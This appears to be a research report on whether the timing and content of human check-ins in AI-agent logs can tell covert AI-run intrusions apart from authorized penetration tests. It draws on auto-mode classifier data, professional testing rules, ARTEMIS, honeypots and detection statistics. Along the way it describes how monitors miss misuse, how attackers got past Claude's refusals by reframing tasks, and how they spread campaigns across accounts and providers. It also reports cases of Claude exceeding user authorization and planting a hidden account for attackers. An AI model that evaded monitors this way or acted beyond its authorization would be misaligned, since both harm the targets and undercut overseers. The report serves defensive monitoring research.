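| Why Claude stopped | Share | Why people interrupted | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| To offer a choice between approaches | 35% | To supply missing technical context or a correction | 32% |
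| To gather diagnostic information or test results | 21% | Claude was slow, stuck or doing too much | 17% |
| To clarify a vague or incomplete request | 13% | They had enough help to continue alone | 7% |
| To request missing credentials or access | 12% | They wanted to take the next step themselves | 7% |
| To get approval before acting | 11% | To change the requirements | 5% |

Only about one stop in nine was a request for approval, the kind of stop closest to the decision gates in GTG-1002. Requests for credentials were slightly more common, so giving an agent a password mid-session is routine. Anthropic trains Claude to ask when a task is ambiguous, so a new model that asks more or less often could change a user's check-in pattern even if the user behaves the same way.

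### Approval fatigue and features that remove prompts

By default, Claude Code asks for permission before it runs a command or modifies a file. After enough of these prompts, people stop paying close attention to what they approve, which is known as approval fatigue. According to Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, users accept 93 percent of the prompts. If each answer were independent, a user would approve 20 prompts in a row about 23 percent of the time. An unbroken run of approvals is therefore ordinary, and it is weak evidence that the user read the prompts.

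Auto mode removes most of these prompts. Fixed rules allow low-risk actions, such as reading files or editing them inside the project. A second model, the classifier, checks everything else, including shell commands, web requests and the creation of subagents. It first makes a quick yes-or-no decision, then reasons at length only about the actions it flagged.

Anthropic tested this process on 10,000 real tool calls by its employees, and it blocked 0.4 percent of the harmless ones. In a separate test of 52 real actions in which Claude had gone beyond what the user had authorized, the classifier let 17 percent through. In most of the failures that Anthropic examined, the classifier correctly identified the action as dangerous but mistakenly treated something the user had said as permission. For example, a request to clean up a proposed code change doesn't authorize overwriting the project's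 history.

When a tool call is blocked, Claude receives the reason and looks for a safer method. The software prompts the user only after three blocks in a row or 20 in total. If a steady 0.4 percent of calls were wrongly blocked, an agent doing harmless work would make about 5,000 calls before reaching 20 blocks. In headless mode, where Claude Code runs without an interactive screen, the software ends the process instead because there is no user to prompt.

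A permission decision is therefore routine in manual mode, but in auto mode it can mean that the classifier has blocked the agent repeatedly, which might interest a monitor more. A provider that pooled decisions from both modes would mistake a switch between modes for a change in behavior.

Auto mode doesn't replace misuse detection, either. Anthropic designed it to guard against agents that are overeager, mistaken, hijacked by planted instructions or misaligned (pursuing goals of their own), not malicious users. Its classifier relies on the user's messages to decide what Claude may do.

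Products are likely to keep moving in this direction. In its February study, Anthropic argued against rules requiring a person to approve every action, because they would create friction without necessarily making anyone safer. It would rather focus on whether people can notice a problem and step in.

### Scheduled runs and agent fleets

Data on interactive sessions leave out the agents that people supervise least. Anthropic's June study excluded non-interactive use, which Anthropic calls "a substantial share of activity". No provider appears to have published a distribution of check-ins for non-interactive use, so the evidence comes from narrower sources.

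Jellyfish Research's *AI Agent Autonomy* analyzes Claude Code telemetry from spring 2026. Jellyfish sells software that tracks the productivity of engineering teams. The 99.9th percentile of working time was 94 minutes, about twice Anthropic's January figure. In 83 percent of the longest turns, a person was active for 30 percent of the time or less, compared with 9 percent of the turns below the 90th percentile.

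Some of the difference from Anthropic's figure may come from the method. Jellyfish counts idle gaps and ends a turn just before the user's next activity, so a turn may include time when the agent had finished and was waiting for a reply. Its telemetry also lacks a field that directly separates interactive from non-interactive use. In a small sample of the longest runs, Jellyfish found one agent that had spent over three hours waiting for an automated build-and-test process and another that ran a scheduled check every ten minutes. Neither agent needed a person or was doing three hours of difficult work.

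Newer systems use fewer resources while agents wait. *Crazy Agent Scale* (Wroblewski, 2026) describes Intent, an open-source system for running large numbers of agents. In Intent, small programs wake an agent when there is a signal to act on, so the gap before its next action would depend on when, say, a test finished. Long-running agents can also "retire" after passing their knowledge to a fresh agent, which would make a single job harder to recognize in the log.

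In an experiment, Anthropic ran a much larger fleet of 1,000 agents, which reproduced a computer-checkable proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in 28.7 hours without a researcher steering them (Martin et al., 2026, *Safely scaling multi-agent teams with Claude Fable 5.2*). One lead agent divided the work among 999 helpers, which used a shared database to claim tasks and store notes. GTG-10007 organized its agents in much the same way.

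During the run, software sent the lead agent 19 automatic reminders of the time remaining, an average of one every 90 minutes. If the reminders arrived as user messages, a careless monitor would mistake them for a person checking in, although nobody was. The 90-minute interval is within the one to four hours that Claude worked in GTG-1002's exploitation example.

Martin and colleagues call this a toy experiment, and it had controls that few users would set up. Each agent worked in a sandbox without internet access, and a classifier checked every shell command and file edit before it ran. But Anthropic also runs many agents in its everyday work, and *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* includes figures on how the company oversees them. Park (2026), in *Anthropic, 내부의 AI 개발 속도를 측정하는 3가지 지표 공개 공개*, a Korean summary, reports that about 30,000 agents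 were active at once on the company's most-used internal platform in August 2026. Automated monitors covered all the agents' actions and blocked 0.002 percent of them, or one in 50,000, while people did about 50 reviews a week.

That is one human review a week for every 600 agents running at a given moment. These are safety reviews, and the employees who set the agents to work may have steered them far more often. Those employees' check-ins may not reach every agent directly, because agents now delegate dozens of separate tasks to subagents, as Wheatley (2026) notes in *Anthropic details practical metrics to help monitor the speed of AI development*. One human message to a lead agent can redirect all of its subagents, whose own logs would contain only instructions from another agent.

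### How fast the baseline moves

Sessions with few or no approvals are already normal among skilled users. More than 40 percent of the most experienced users' sessions run on full auto-approve. Long unattended stretches were still rare in interactive use in early 2026, when about one turn in a thousand lasted longer than 45 minutes. Fleets and scheduled jobs, however, are designed to run for hours without a person. A monitor that treated sparse check-ins as unusual would be roughly accurate for beginners working interactively, but it would misjudge much of the work that experienced users delegate.

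The baseline can also shift within months. Interventions per session at Anthropic fell by 39 percent between August and December 2025, and the 99.9th percentile of turn length rose by more than 80 percent in about three months. If a provider had set an alarm at 25 minutes in October, expecting it to go off for at most one turn in a thousand, it would have gone off more often by January, though users had done nothing wrong. Raising the threshold to 45 minutes would have restored the original rate, but the alarm would then have missed an attacker's agent that worked alone for 40 minutes.

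More recent figures suggest that demands on human attention have grown since then. Neely (2026), in *When agents scale, human-sized systems break first (Anthropic)*, cites an Anthropic engineering post reporting that the company's merged code changes rose from about 2,500 a day in May 2026 to more than 30,000 in September. Unless total review time also grew twelvefold, people spent less time on each change on average. Neely calls Anthropic an extreme case, and most companies will be well behind it.

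A provider couldn't assume these trends will continue, because the longest turns shortened for a while in early 2026 and a faster model can reverse the trend again. It would need separate baselines for interactive sessions, scheduled jobs and fleets, and would have to remeasure them whenever a new model or approval feature changed how often agents stop.

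## Do authorized penetration tests look different from covert intrusions?

Companies pay penetration testers to attack their systems, so a tester's agent scans networks, exploits flaws and collects passwords much as an intruder's agent does. Ordinary coding sessions contain almost none of this. A rule that separates known attacks from coding sessions may therefore only be detecting security work, whether or not it was authorized.

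Suppose a monitor flags every session in which a person approves a move from scanning to exploitation. To use made-up numbers, it might flag 90 of 100 attacks, 10 of 10,000 coding sessions, and 900 of 1,000 authorized tests. A provider could use it to distinguish attacks from coding, but not from authorized tests, because it would flag 90% of both. An AI-run intrusion should be compared with an authorized test that also uses an AI agent.

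Nobody appears to have published check-in records from both authorized penetration tests and covert intrusions, so the comparison has to rest on professional guidance, how researchers build and run testing agents, and Anthropic's accounts of attackers.

### What testers and clients settle in advance

*Technical Guide to Information Security Testing and Assessment* (Scarfone, Souppaya and colleagues, 2008), an influential guide from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), divides a penetration test into planning, discovery, attack and reporting. During planning, before any testing begins, the client and the testers write rules of engagement, a document that authorizes actions the client's own policies normally forbid, such as breaking into a machine. It names the testers and their contacts and lists the systems in scope, the systems to leave alone, the hours of work and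 the permitted techniques. It also covers what testers must do with any data they collect. The leader of the test team and the client's senior managers sign it.

*Pre-engagement Interactions*, part of the Penetration Testing Execution Standard (PTES), tells testers not to begin until the customer has signed a Permission to Test. Testers must also confirm that the customer owns the targets, because a machine on the list might belong to a hospital or a government agency. A customer can't give permission for the companies that host its systems, so a cloud provider may have to agree separately. PTES also recommends an emergency contact list that includes two technical contacts at the customer and two at each target organization, if possible with two ways to reach each person at any hour.

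### The same gates, with earlier decisions

GTG-1002's operators approved exploitation, the use of stolen credentials and the final choice of data to take. Professional guidance calls for decisions at the same three points, but the client usually makes them before the test begins.

The rules of engagement state whether testers may exploit flaws or only look for them. PTES includes a standard question for the client about how the team should proceed once it has penetrated a system. The options include searching that machine for further weaknesses and trying to gain full control of it. The client can choose how hard the team tries to crack the passwords stored there, from not at all to an exhaustive search. Testers and clients also discuss in advance which data the testers may look at.

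A professional penetration test involves two kinds of consent. The client authorizes the tester in a signed document, which may never appear in the agent's log. The tester then gives the agent instructions, which do appear there. When the agent asks for approval before exploitation, an authorized tester can type "proceed" within seconds because the client agreed to it two weeks earlier, and an intruder can respond just as quickly because they don't care about permission.

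Some decisions arise during a test. Scarfone and colleagues say that testers need specific permission, normally in writing, to depart from the plan. If a tester gains administrator rights on a critical system, the client should hear about it immediately. If the test causes an incident, or the testers find a real intruder, they should stop work on the affected systems until the client lets them resume. For a one-month test, the guide suggests weekly meetings, with daily reports while the testers are exploiting systems. PTES recommends a short meeting every day.

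An agent's log might show hours of waiting in either a well-run test or an intrusion, since a tester may be consulting the client and an intruder may be getting instructions from a superior.

Stealth isn't a reliable difference either. In covert testing, as the NIST guide describes it, the client's senior management approves the test but its IT staff don't know about it. The testers slow down their scans to avoid notice. These tests often stop at a fixed point, such as a certain level of access. That limit would add a gate to the log, but an espionage group could set the same one.

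### Testing agents need fewer and fewer approvals

PentestGPT, one of the best-known AI testing systems, originally needed a person to run every command. *Big Enough to Break Out* (Lovelace et al., 2026) describes this older version, in which one model session keeps the plan, a second turns the current task into commands, and a third interprets the results. The human operator pastes each command's output back in.

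In the experiments by Lovelace et al., the human operator ran whatever PentestGPT proposed and didn't choose actions, correct the model or change the plan. If a test took 200 commands, the log would contain 200 messages from a person and no human decisions. A monitor that counted messages would rate this as very close supervision. The newer PentestGPT runs autonomously, so most of those messages would disappear, even though a model does the planning in both versions.

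Other recent designs also avoid human input during the run. *APT-Agent* (2026) presents an agent that scans, picks an exploit and manages the resulting access with no human input beyond the target's address. *ATOBench* (2026), a benchmark for testing agents, instructs the agent to treat its prompt as the declaration of scope and not to ask the user for clarification.

A provider that reads an agent's prompt may expect human check-ins that don't happen. In the experiments in *Dynamic Cyber Ranges* (2026), the attack agent's prompt forbids work without written authorization and requires the operator's confirmation before any destructive step. In practice, the operator sent messages once per session and the agent did everything else alone.

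Software can also produce what look like human check-ins. *A Survey of LLM-Driven Penetration Testing* (2026) describes a system that compares an agent's recorded actions with European rules on AI and data protection, then inserts short corrections into the agent's next planning prompt. In a log, these corrections could easily be mistaken for a human supervisor's.

### ARTEMIS on a live network

*Comparing AI Agents to Cybersecurity Professionals in Real-World Penetration Testing* (Lin, Jones et al., 2025) provides the most realistic evidence. It compares ten security professionals with several AI agents on a university's computer science networks, which contained about 8,000 machines in real use. The researchers' own system, ARTEMIS, uses a supervisor agent to create subagents for particular tasks and a separate module to try to reproduce each finding before submitting it. The better of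 two ARTEMIS configurations found nine valid vulnerabilities and finished second overall, ahead of nine of the ten professionals.

ARTEMIS worked for 16 hours, and the researchers scored the first ten. It started from a prompt that listed the permitted address ranges, login details and constraints, and the study describes no point at which it had to ask a person for approval. The opening prompt isn't a check-in, so the log of this authorized test apparently contained no check-ins. The spies behind GTG-1002 made perhaps four to six decisions per campaign, so on this comparison they steered their agent more than the researchers steered ARTEMIS.

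People were nevertheless supervising ARTEMIS closely. A member of the research team watched the agent at all times and could kill its process, shut down its machine or cut its network connection. Someone from the university's IT department monitored the network, and the IT team manually approved flagged actions that its defenses would otherwise have blocked. A model provider can't see those approvals, because they happened at the target's end, and its records don't show when someone watches an agent without intervening.

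The human testers and the agents had different instructions for risky steps. The professionals had to pause and ask for explicit permission before any action that was more likely to cause harm than to provide value. The agent's prompt included an instruction to identify exploits that would disrupt the network "but do not trigger them". An agent has no reason to ask for approval when an action is always forbidden, so a tester who bans dangerous actions outright may leave fewer check-ins than one who considers them case by case.

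Long absences were also normal among the professionals. Some started scans and came back later for the results. The researchers found no correlation between how long each person spent actively typing and how well they succeeded.

ARTEMIS avoids check-ins by design. Lin and colleagues criticize tools such as Codex and Claude Code for frequently returning to the user before they have achieved much. When ARTEMIS's supervisor model signals that it has finished, the software summarizes the work, clears the conversation and starts a new session. One configuration could also then switch to a different supervisor model, using models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google. Each company would then have seen only part of the test, as it would if an attacker spread a campaign across several providers.

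Claude Code refused the university task outright, but ARTEMIS met no refusals when it used the same Claude model. Lin and colleagues attribute the difference to the surrounding software and the prompts. GTG-1002 also got past Claude's refusals by changing how it presented the work, so getting past refusals doesn't distinguish an attacker from a researcher.

The study shows that a carefully supervised authorized test can run without check-ins, but not how often this happens, because it covers only one network and two ARTEMIS runs. Commercial tests also usually last one to two weeks, which leaves more time for clients to intervene.

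### What a check-in can prove

The content of check-ins might distinguish authorized tests from covert intrusions if their number and timing don't. Professional guidance suggests six subjects that an honest tester would have reason to mention. The messages in this table are invented.

| Subject | What a tester might write | What a provider could verify | What remains a claim |
|---|---|---|---|
| Proof of permission | "The client signed the rules of engagement on Monday" | Nothing from the log alone | That the owner agreed |
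| Named client | "This is for Example Bank" | That the bank exists and, in some cases, that it registered the target addresses | That the bank hired this user |
| Exclusions | "Leave out the payroll database" | Whether the agent's visible actions avoided it | Who asked for the exclusion and why |
| Found data | "Prove we can read the table, but don't copy it" | Whether the agent copied data in calls the provider can see | What people did with other tools |
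| Cleanup | "Delete the test account we created" | Whether the agent ran the deletion and it appeared to succeed | That no other way in remains |
| Reporting | "Write up the flaw and how to fix it" | That the agent wrote a report | That the owner received it |

Instructions about exclusions, data and cleanup are the most useful because a provider can compare them with the agent's later actions. If a person tells the agent to leave out the payroll database, and the agent copies it anyway without the person objecting, the instruction was probably for show or the agent made a serious mistake. Following the instructions is only weak evidence of an authorized test, because intruders also avoid systems that might expose them and delete accounts to hide a break-in.

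The report template in Lin and colleagues' study lists leftovers to remove, giving a test account as its example. In GTG-1002's database theft, Claude created a hidden account so that the attackers could return. These accounts serve different purposes, but an attacker could tell an agent to delete one account and keep another that it created in a different session.

### Attackers who follow the professional script

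GTG-1002's operators claimed to work for security firms, and their tools were consistent with that claim. Anthropic found that they relied overwhelmingly on open-source penetration-testing software, including ordinary scanners and password crackers, and ran commands on dedicated testing machines. Claude's running notes on the attack also resembled a professional tester's records. The NIST guide recommends that testers keep a step-by-step log so that a client can later tell their actions from a real attacker's.

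Another group, GTG-50020, copied the working methods more closely. Anthropic describes it as a Russian-speaking actor that was motivated by money and had earlier attacked hotel-booking and financial technology platforms. It took about 26 gigabytes of data from one victim and sought between $1.5 million and $2.5 million through extortion or by selling the data.

Scope files and incremental reports don't reliably distinguish authorized tests from covert intrusions. GTG-50020's operator used both. The operator kept a scope file for each target, which launched a workflow that sent out reconnaissance and exploitation agents in parallel. The workflow retested their findings, merged those that gave working access into a growing report, and moved on to the next target. A professional tester would also be expected to have a scope file, and ARTEMIS also checks findings before it reports them.

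The same actor also ran an open-source testing platform whose agents looked for flaws and exploited them without supervision. The agents did both in one workflow, so there may have been no point at which a person decided whether to exploit a flaw. The actor therefore used both a human-directed process that resembled a professional test and an automated one that resembled *APT-Agent*.

Even a report that reaches the owner doesn't prove good faith. An attacker linked to the ShinyHunters collective claimed to have collected rewards of $2,000 and $5,000 for reporting flaws to two companies that they had also infiltrated and extorted. The attacker said these rewards, known as bug bounties, came through HackerOne, a platform that runs bounty programs. If the claim is true, a provider that phoned either company might have heard that this person had submitted a useful report.

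In a bug bounty, permission can also cover only part of a session. A program might allow someone to test a login page but not to copy the customer records behind it. An agent told "this is part of their bounty program" could start within the program's rules and be outside them an hour later.

### Which differences are hard to fake

An attacker who knows how professional penetration testers write can easily copy their wording. A claim of permission, a client's name, a list of exclusions and a tidy report all take a few minutes to write, or less if a model writes them.

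Restraint with data is harder for an attacker to imitate. PTES advises testers to prove access without taking sensitive information, for example with a screenshot of a database's structure. GTG-1002 stole the contents of databases. To look like a careful tester, a data thief would have to give up the theft or carry it out where the provider couldn't see it. The second option is often practical, because the agent could find a working password and run one harmless query, and an ordinary script could copy the database later.

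Some honest testers also go further than PTES advises. Lin and colleagues' scoring rewarded participants for demonstrating an exploit's real impact, which could include taking data. An exploited flaw earned points for how hard it was to detect plus points for how hard it was to exploit, while a flaw that was only verified earned its detection points minus a fifth of its exploitation points. A flaw rated 4 for detection and 5 for exploitation would earn 9 points if exploited and 3 if only verified. Data handling is therefore useful but not decisive evidence, and it usually becomes available after the break-in.

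The list of targets may help a provider tell an intrusion from an authorized test earlier. GTG-50020 attacked roughly thirty AI companies in about four days. If each had commissioned a one-week test, the tests would have required about thirty weeks of work and thirty sets of permissions, so a provider could reasonably doubt a claim that the attacks were authorized. But a bounty hunter can legitimately probe many companies under standing programs, and an attacker can divide the targets among accounts. This evidence also comes from the agent's actions across a campaign, and the check-ins add little to it.

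### Why ownership lies outside the log

A log can show which machine an agent attacked, but not whether the owner gave permission. Any statement about permission in the log comes from the user, the user's software, or an agent repeating what it was told. More detailed logging would record that statement more completely but would not verify it.

A provider can start by checking public registration records to see whether the target addresses belong to the claimed client, as the NIST guide advises testers to do. If a user claims to be testing a bank while the agent scans a government ministry, the mismatch is strong grounds for suspicion. A match is much weaker evidence of authorization, since an attacker can name the bank they are attacking. The records may also show only the cloud company that hosts a system. Private addresses inside a company's network have no public owner record, and an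 agent that has broken in may work mostly with those.

Knowing who the customer is doesn't show whether the activity is authorized either. GTG-50020 stole AI access keys from a vendor and automatically switched its attacks to use them, so the activity appeared to come from a legitimate customer. Even verifying that a customer is a real security firm doesn't show that the target hired it.

dos Santos (2026), in *From Capability to Assurance in Autonomous Penetration-Testing Harnesses*, proposes consent that software can check. The client would sign a digital grant that names the operator, the permitted targets and actions, and an expiry date. The software around the agent would compare every action with the grant, and nothing typed during the session could widen it. A person could still tell the agent to attack another machine, but the software would refuse.

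Current systems fall short of this. Dos Santos examined five and found no enforced authorization in the published material for four of them. The fifth, NeuroSploit, which dos Santos developed, enforced it only partly. It rejected forged and altered grants, but when a valid grant didn't cover its main target, it surveyed the target anyway and logged the start of the job as allowed.

NeuroSploit's signature also proves only that the signer held a secret key, which others besides the client may hold. Dos Santos recommends a scheme in which the client keeps the signing key and the tester's software can only check signatures. Even then, an attacker could create a key and label it with the victim's name. A provider would have to confirm the key with the target's owner, through a contact it had found independently. For a covert test, that contact would have to be senior enough to know about it,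 because IT staff who hadn't been told could mistakenly say it was unauthorized.

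## How much can a handful of timestamps reveal?

A provider can't tell for certain from a log whether a target's owner gave permission, but the check-ins might still be evidence for or against misuse. To measure how strong that evidence is, the provider can treat each check-in as an event with a time and a label for its content. The sample log in the first section then becomes four timed events, labeled grant, approval, correction and refusal.

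### The likelihood ratio

The likelihood ratio of a pattern is its probability in malicious runs divided by its probability in legitimate ones. If a pattern appears in 30 percent of malicious runs and 10 percent of legitimate ones, its ratio is 3. A ratio of 1 is no evidence either way, and a ratio below 1 favors legitimate use. The chance that a particular run is malicious depends on both the ratio and the base rate, which is the share of all runs that are malicious.

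Labels work the same way. Suppose 2 percent of attackers' corrections exclude a machine from the attack, compared with 10 percent of authorized testers' corrections. An instruction to leave out the mail server would then have a ratio of 0.2 and count in the user's favor.

Both halves of the ratio have to come from data. Because no such data are public for check-ins, the next example uses invented averages.

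### An example with invented averages

Suppose a monitor counts the check-ins in one long run, where attackers average 5 and legitimate users average 10. The simplest model of these check-ins is a Poisson process, in which events happen independently at a constant average rate. *Modeling bursts and heavy tails in human dynamics* gives the probability of exactly n events as e^(−λ) × λ^n / n!, where λ is the average count.

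The probability of five or fewer check-ins in a run is 61.6 percent for attackers and 6.7 percent for legitimate users. A rule that flags such runs would therefore have a likelihood ratio of about 9, which sounds useful.

But if the agent is breaking into machines, the monitor has to distinguish attackers from authorized testers, so the average for all legitimate users hardly matters. If testers average 6 check-ins, the same rule flags 44.6 percent of their runs, and the ratio falls to about 1.4.

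The exact count is more informative than the rule. When attackers average a check-ins and the comparison group averages b, the ratio for a run with n check-ins is e^(b−a) × (a/b)^n. Compared with users who average 10, a run with no check-ins has a ratio of 148, and each check-in halves it. The sample log, with four check-ins, would have a ratio of about 9.3. Compared with testers, a run with no check-ins has a ratio of only 2.7, and each check-in reduces it by a sixth, so the sample log would have a ratio of 1.3. No check-in count would therefore be even three times as probable under misuse as under authorized testing.

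A provider can combine independent runs by multiplying their ratios or, equivalently, adding the logarithms. With natural logarithms, the evidence is measured in nats, and a ratio of 1,000 is 6.91 nats. If the runs are malicious, each adds a × ln(a/b) + b − a nats on average.

| Comparison group (invented averages) | Share flagged by "5 or fewer" | Ratio of the rule | Average evidence per malicious run | Runs needed to expect 6.91 nats |
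|---|---|---|---|---|
| Legitimate users, averaging 10 | 6.7% | 9.2 | 1.53 nats | About 5 |
| Authorized testers, averaging 6 | 44.6% | 1.4 | 0.088 nats | About 78 |

The attack on nine Mexican government agencies took 34 live sessions, fewer than half of the seventy-eight runs. If each session counted as one run in this model, the expected total would be 3 nats, or a ratio of about 20, by the end of the attack.

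### Why real runs carry less evidence

Runs by the same user aren't independent, because people have habits. Suppose that testers average 6 check-ins per run, but one honest tester averages 4. Each of this tester's runs would add an average of 0.27 nats of evidence for misuse, so after about 26 runs the monitor would calculate a ratio of 1,000 in favor of misuse. Further runs would only give a more precise estimate of how often this tester checks in.

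*Template Ageing and Longitudinal Verification in Fixed-Text Keystroke Dynamics* (2026), a study of typing rhythm, estimates its uncertainty by resampling whole participants because trials from the same participant are not independent. A misuse monitor would likewise need to count users instead of runs, which is difficult when one attacker has several accounts or several operators share a campaign.

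A constant rate is also a poor assumption. *The origin of bursts and heavy tails in human dynamics* explains that in a Poisson process, the gaps between events are similar in length and long delays are virtually absent. People tend to act in bursts separated by long silences. According to *Computational Human Dynamics* (2019), many measured gaps follow log-normal, Weibull or power-law distributions, which allow for much more variation. Researchers have disagreed about the cause. *Measuring and Modeling Bursty Human Phenomena* (2024) lists a 2008 paper that offers a Poisson explanation for the very long gaps in e-mail communication.

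Whatever the cause, clustering makes counts vary more from run to run, which weakens the evidence. Suppose the averages stay at 5 for attacks and 10 for legitimate runs, but every group's counts follow a negative binomial distribution with a shape parameter of 2, which raises the variance of the legitimate count from 10 to 60. The "5 or fewer" rule would still catch 64 percent of attacks, but it would also flag 33 percent of legitimate runs, and the ratio of the two rates would fall from about 9 to 1.9. If attacks were instead compared with testers who average 6, the ratio would be about 1.15.

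### Regular intervals

Counting check-ins ignores their spacing, which might hold more information. Evenly spaced check-ins suggest that a timer produced them. The timer could be part of an attacker's scheduled job, but a legitimate project can use one too. In Anthropic's thousand-agent mathematics experiment, software sent the lead agent a reminder about every 90 minutes. A project manager who checks on an agent every hour on the hour would leave much the same pattern.

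Security teams have long searched for regular timing in network traffic. Malware often contacts its controller at set intervals to show that it is still available, which is known as beaconing. *BAYWATCH* (Hu, Jang et al., 2016) searched more than 30 billion events from a company with over 130,000 devices. Legitimate programs also contact servers at regular intervals, for example to check for updates, so it needed eight filtering steps to isolate the malicious cases.

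In *MORTON*, Daihes, Tzaban and colleagues (2020) compared their detector with a version of BAYWATCH and a third method. They first added simulated malware traffic to real records from 16,000 devices. At a false-positive rate of 1 percent, MORTON found 77 percent of the simulated infections. BAYWATCH's false-positive rate was at least 14.4 percent without additional filters.

They then ran the detectors for a week on two companies with 20,000 users. BAYWATCH made 365 detections, and the researchers could verify only 19 percent as malicious. Some of the others may have been malware not yet reported, but one was a legitimate trading tool that a computer contacted every two minutes. MORTON made 77 detections, and the researchers verified 62 percent of them. Daihes and colleagues attribute MORTON's better result to its training on examples of malware timing rather than regular timing in general.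 Check-in research has no comparable set of training examples.

Regularity is also common. *Global Analysis with Aggregation-based Beaconing Detection across Large Campus Networks* (Zhang, Dong and colleagues, 2023) reports more than 15,000 domain names a day with periodic traffic on university networks. The system it describes sent about 10 cases a day to human analysts, and chose them using other information as well, including each domain's history and connections.

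These detectors have far more events to analyze than a check-in monitor would. In the MORTON simulation, malware contacted its server every 2 to 12 hours, which produces 14 to 84 intervals in a week, while five check-ins produce only four.

*When Agents Look Like Beacons* (Sohail, 2026) shows how a detector can miss malware when it has too few events. Sohail ran RITA, a popular beacon detector, on simulated traffic from agents, people and malware. RITA scored every type 0.0, even malware that contacted its server at nearly constant intervals. Each one-minute test of the malware had produced fewer than 12 connection records, and RITA reports 0.0 instead of "unknown" when there are fewer records than its minimum. A check-in monitor with the same design would report no sign of misuse for an attacker who checked in three times.

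### Reply delays

Reply delays depend more directly on the person than the gaps between check-ins do. But an honest tester's delays can match an intruder's, whether they are short because the client has already agreed or long because the tester has to consult the client.

A reply faster than any human could manage is better evidence, but only evidence that software sent it. Reworr and Volkov (2025), in *LLM Agent Honeypot*, used this idea in late 2024 to look for AI agents among attackers on the open internet. They set up a honeypot, a deliberately vulnerable server that attracts attackers so researchers can study them, and planted instructions on it that a language model might follow but an ordinary attack script would not. They also timed the replies. In their own tests, agents built on OpenAI's GPT-4o typically answered within 1.7 seconds, while people needed several seconds to read and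 type.

Most of the ordinary scripts that attacked the honeypot also replied in under 1.7 seconds. Speed could therefore separate machines from people, but the researchers needed the planted instructions to tell AI agents from simpler programs. Over about three months, the honeypot recorded 8,130,731 attack attempts, of which 8 may have come from AI agents. In one of the eight, the attacker followed the instructions but often took more than 10 seconds between commands. The researchers thought this was probably a person, though they couldn't rule out a slow agent.

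By December 2025, the public dashboard for Palisade Research's *LLM Agent Honeypot* listed 16.6 million interactions. Fourteen had passed the planted-instruction test, and only three of those had also passed the timing test. The other eleven could have been people, slower agents or people working with an AI model. The 1.7-second figure may not apply to newer models, since one that reasons at length before each command could easily take longer.

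The threshold doesn't transfer well to approvals, either. People in the honeypot had to read a message and type an answer, but someone who expects a permission prompt can click "allow" in under a second. A monitor would need a separate threshold for clicks, and it still couldn't distinguish a quick click from an approval script with a short delay.

Reworr has since switched to a different method. In *Say Shibboleth*, Pasquini, Reworr and colleagues (2026) found that planted instructions are unreliable against frontier models and can alert an attacking agent to the trap. Their new honeypots offer the agent something useful, such as a set of access keys, but first require it to name its model or write a short work record. On two of the traps, the researchers used these answers to correctly identify the attacking model, out of 15 candidates, in 90 to 92 percent of runs.

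Another trap identifies the harness, the software around the model, partly by timing. It holds one request open for 150 seconds and records when the harness stops waiting or lets the model move on. Combined with other clues, this timing correctly identified which of four harnesses was in use in 92 percent of runs.

Every agent in the experiment had an offensive task, so the results can't show how an attacker differs from an honest user, but they do show that identifying the model works about equally well whatever the attacker's task. Pasquini and colleagues use the name the agent gives if it looks valid, and otherwise a classifier trained on the models' writing. The accuracy of this combined method stayed within one percentage point on a kind of task missing from the training data. The classifier alone was less stable, and its accuracy on one trap fell from 45 to 36 percent. Stability across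 tasks is useful for identifying models, but it also means the result can't reveal what the agent is being used for.

Work on browsing agents suggests how many timestamps such methods need. In *Known By Their Actions*, Lugoloobi, Marro and colleagues (2026) tried to identify which of 14 models was operating a web browser, and pauses between actions were the most useful clue. Their macro-F1, an average score across the models where 1 is perfect, was 0.27 after 10 events, 0.56 after 50 and 0.72 after 100. A classifier trained on one harness did little better than chance on another. An agent produces 100 events quickly, but GTG-1002's operators made perhaps four to six decisions in a whole campaign.

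*FP-Agent* (Wang, Shafiq and Vekaria, 2026) also distinguished seven browsing agents from human visitors by how they typed, scrolled and moved the mouse. Its stated aim is detection "regardless of intent".

### Typing rhythm

Each keystroke in a typed check-in has its own timestamp. People differ in how long they hold keys down and how long they pause between them, and researchers have used these differences to verify identity. They often report an equal error rate, which *Keystroke Dynamics* (2023) explains as the point where the rate of wrongly accepting impostors equals the rate of wrongly rejecting the real user.

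*TypeNet* (Acien, Morales and colleagues, 2020) reached an equal error rate of 4.8 percent with 1,000 test users. The system compared one new sample with five earlier samples from each person, all 50 keystrokes long. With 100,000 test users, it performed less than 5 percent worse in relative terms.

Even fifty keystrokes is seven times the length of "proceed". *Active Authentication of Keyboard Users* (2018), which tested 736 people, used windows of 550 keystrokes, and someone would have to type "proceed" 79 times to fill one. A message also usually reaches the provider whole, with a single timestamp, so the provider would first have to start recording individual keystrokes.

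If it did, it could perhaps detect that a different person had taken over an account. That person might be a thief or a colleague covering the night shift, and the usual user could also look like a different person after breaking a wrist or changing keyboards.

*Keystroke Dynamics Against Academic Dishonesty in the Age of LLMs* (2024) tests whether typing rhythm can show that someone is writing with the help of a language model. Accuracy reached 85.7 percent when the training and test data came from the same dataset. In the tests designed to work for any user, accuracy was only 64 to 67 percent, and the false positive and false negative rates were both about 40 percent. A misuse monitor would mostly be applied to people who were not in its training data, and it would have to infer something much less visible than whether they were composing their own sentences.

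### Check-ins at phase changes

GTG-1002's operators gave their approvals around changes of phase. A monitor could look for this pattern by counting how many check-ins fall close to a change of phase, but it would have to infer the phases from the agent's tool calls.

A few timestamps can be enough to show that check-ins don't align with phase changes by coincidence. In an invented four-hour run with three phase changes, suppose a check-in counts as aligned if it comes within five minutes of a phase change. These windows total 30 minutes, an eighth of the run. If four check-ins came at random times, the chance that all four would be aligned is one in 4,096.

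This makes random timing very unlikely, but honest users don't check in at random times either. If an agent stops at the end of each phase and waits, the check-ins of anyone who answers promptly will line up with the phases. This happens in products that ask users to approve a plan and in professional tests that stop at an agreed level of access. To calculate the likelihood ratio, a provider would need to know how often authorized testers' check-ins line up this way. If 90 percent of attacks and 85 percent of tests showed full alignment, the ratio would be 1.06, even though random timing would produce full alignment only once in 4,096 cases.

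Phase alignment is the only one of these timing features for which researchers haven't tested anything closely similar. It also best matches the known attacks, so it would be a sensible first choice for a provider that wanted to measure check-ins.

### Hour of day

For years, investigators have used the hours state hackers work to estimate where they live. The security firm ESET studied Fancy Bear, a group it considers likely to be state-sponsored, which targeted almost 1,900 people between March and September 2015. According to IBTimes UK's *DNC hackers Fancy Bear targeted over 1,000 high-profile individuals*, the group's activity matched a nine-to-five day in the UTC+3 time zone, which includes Moscow.

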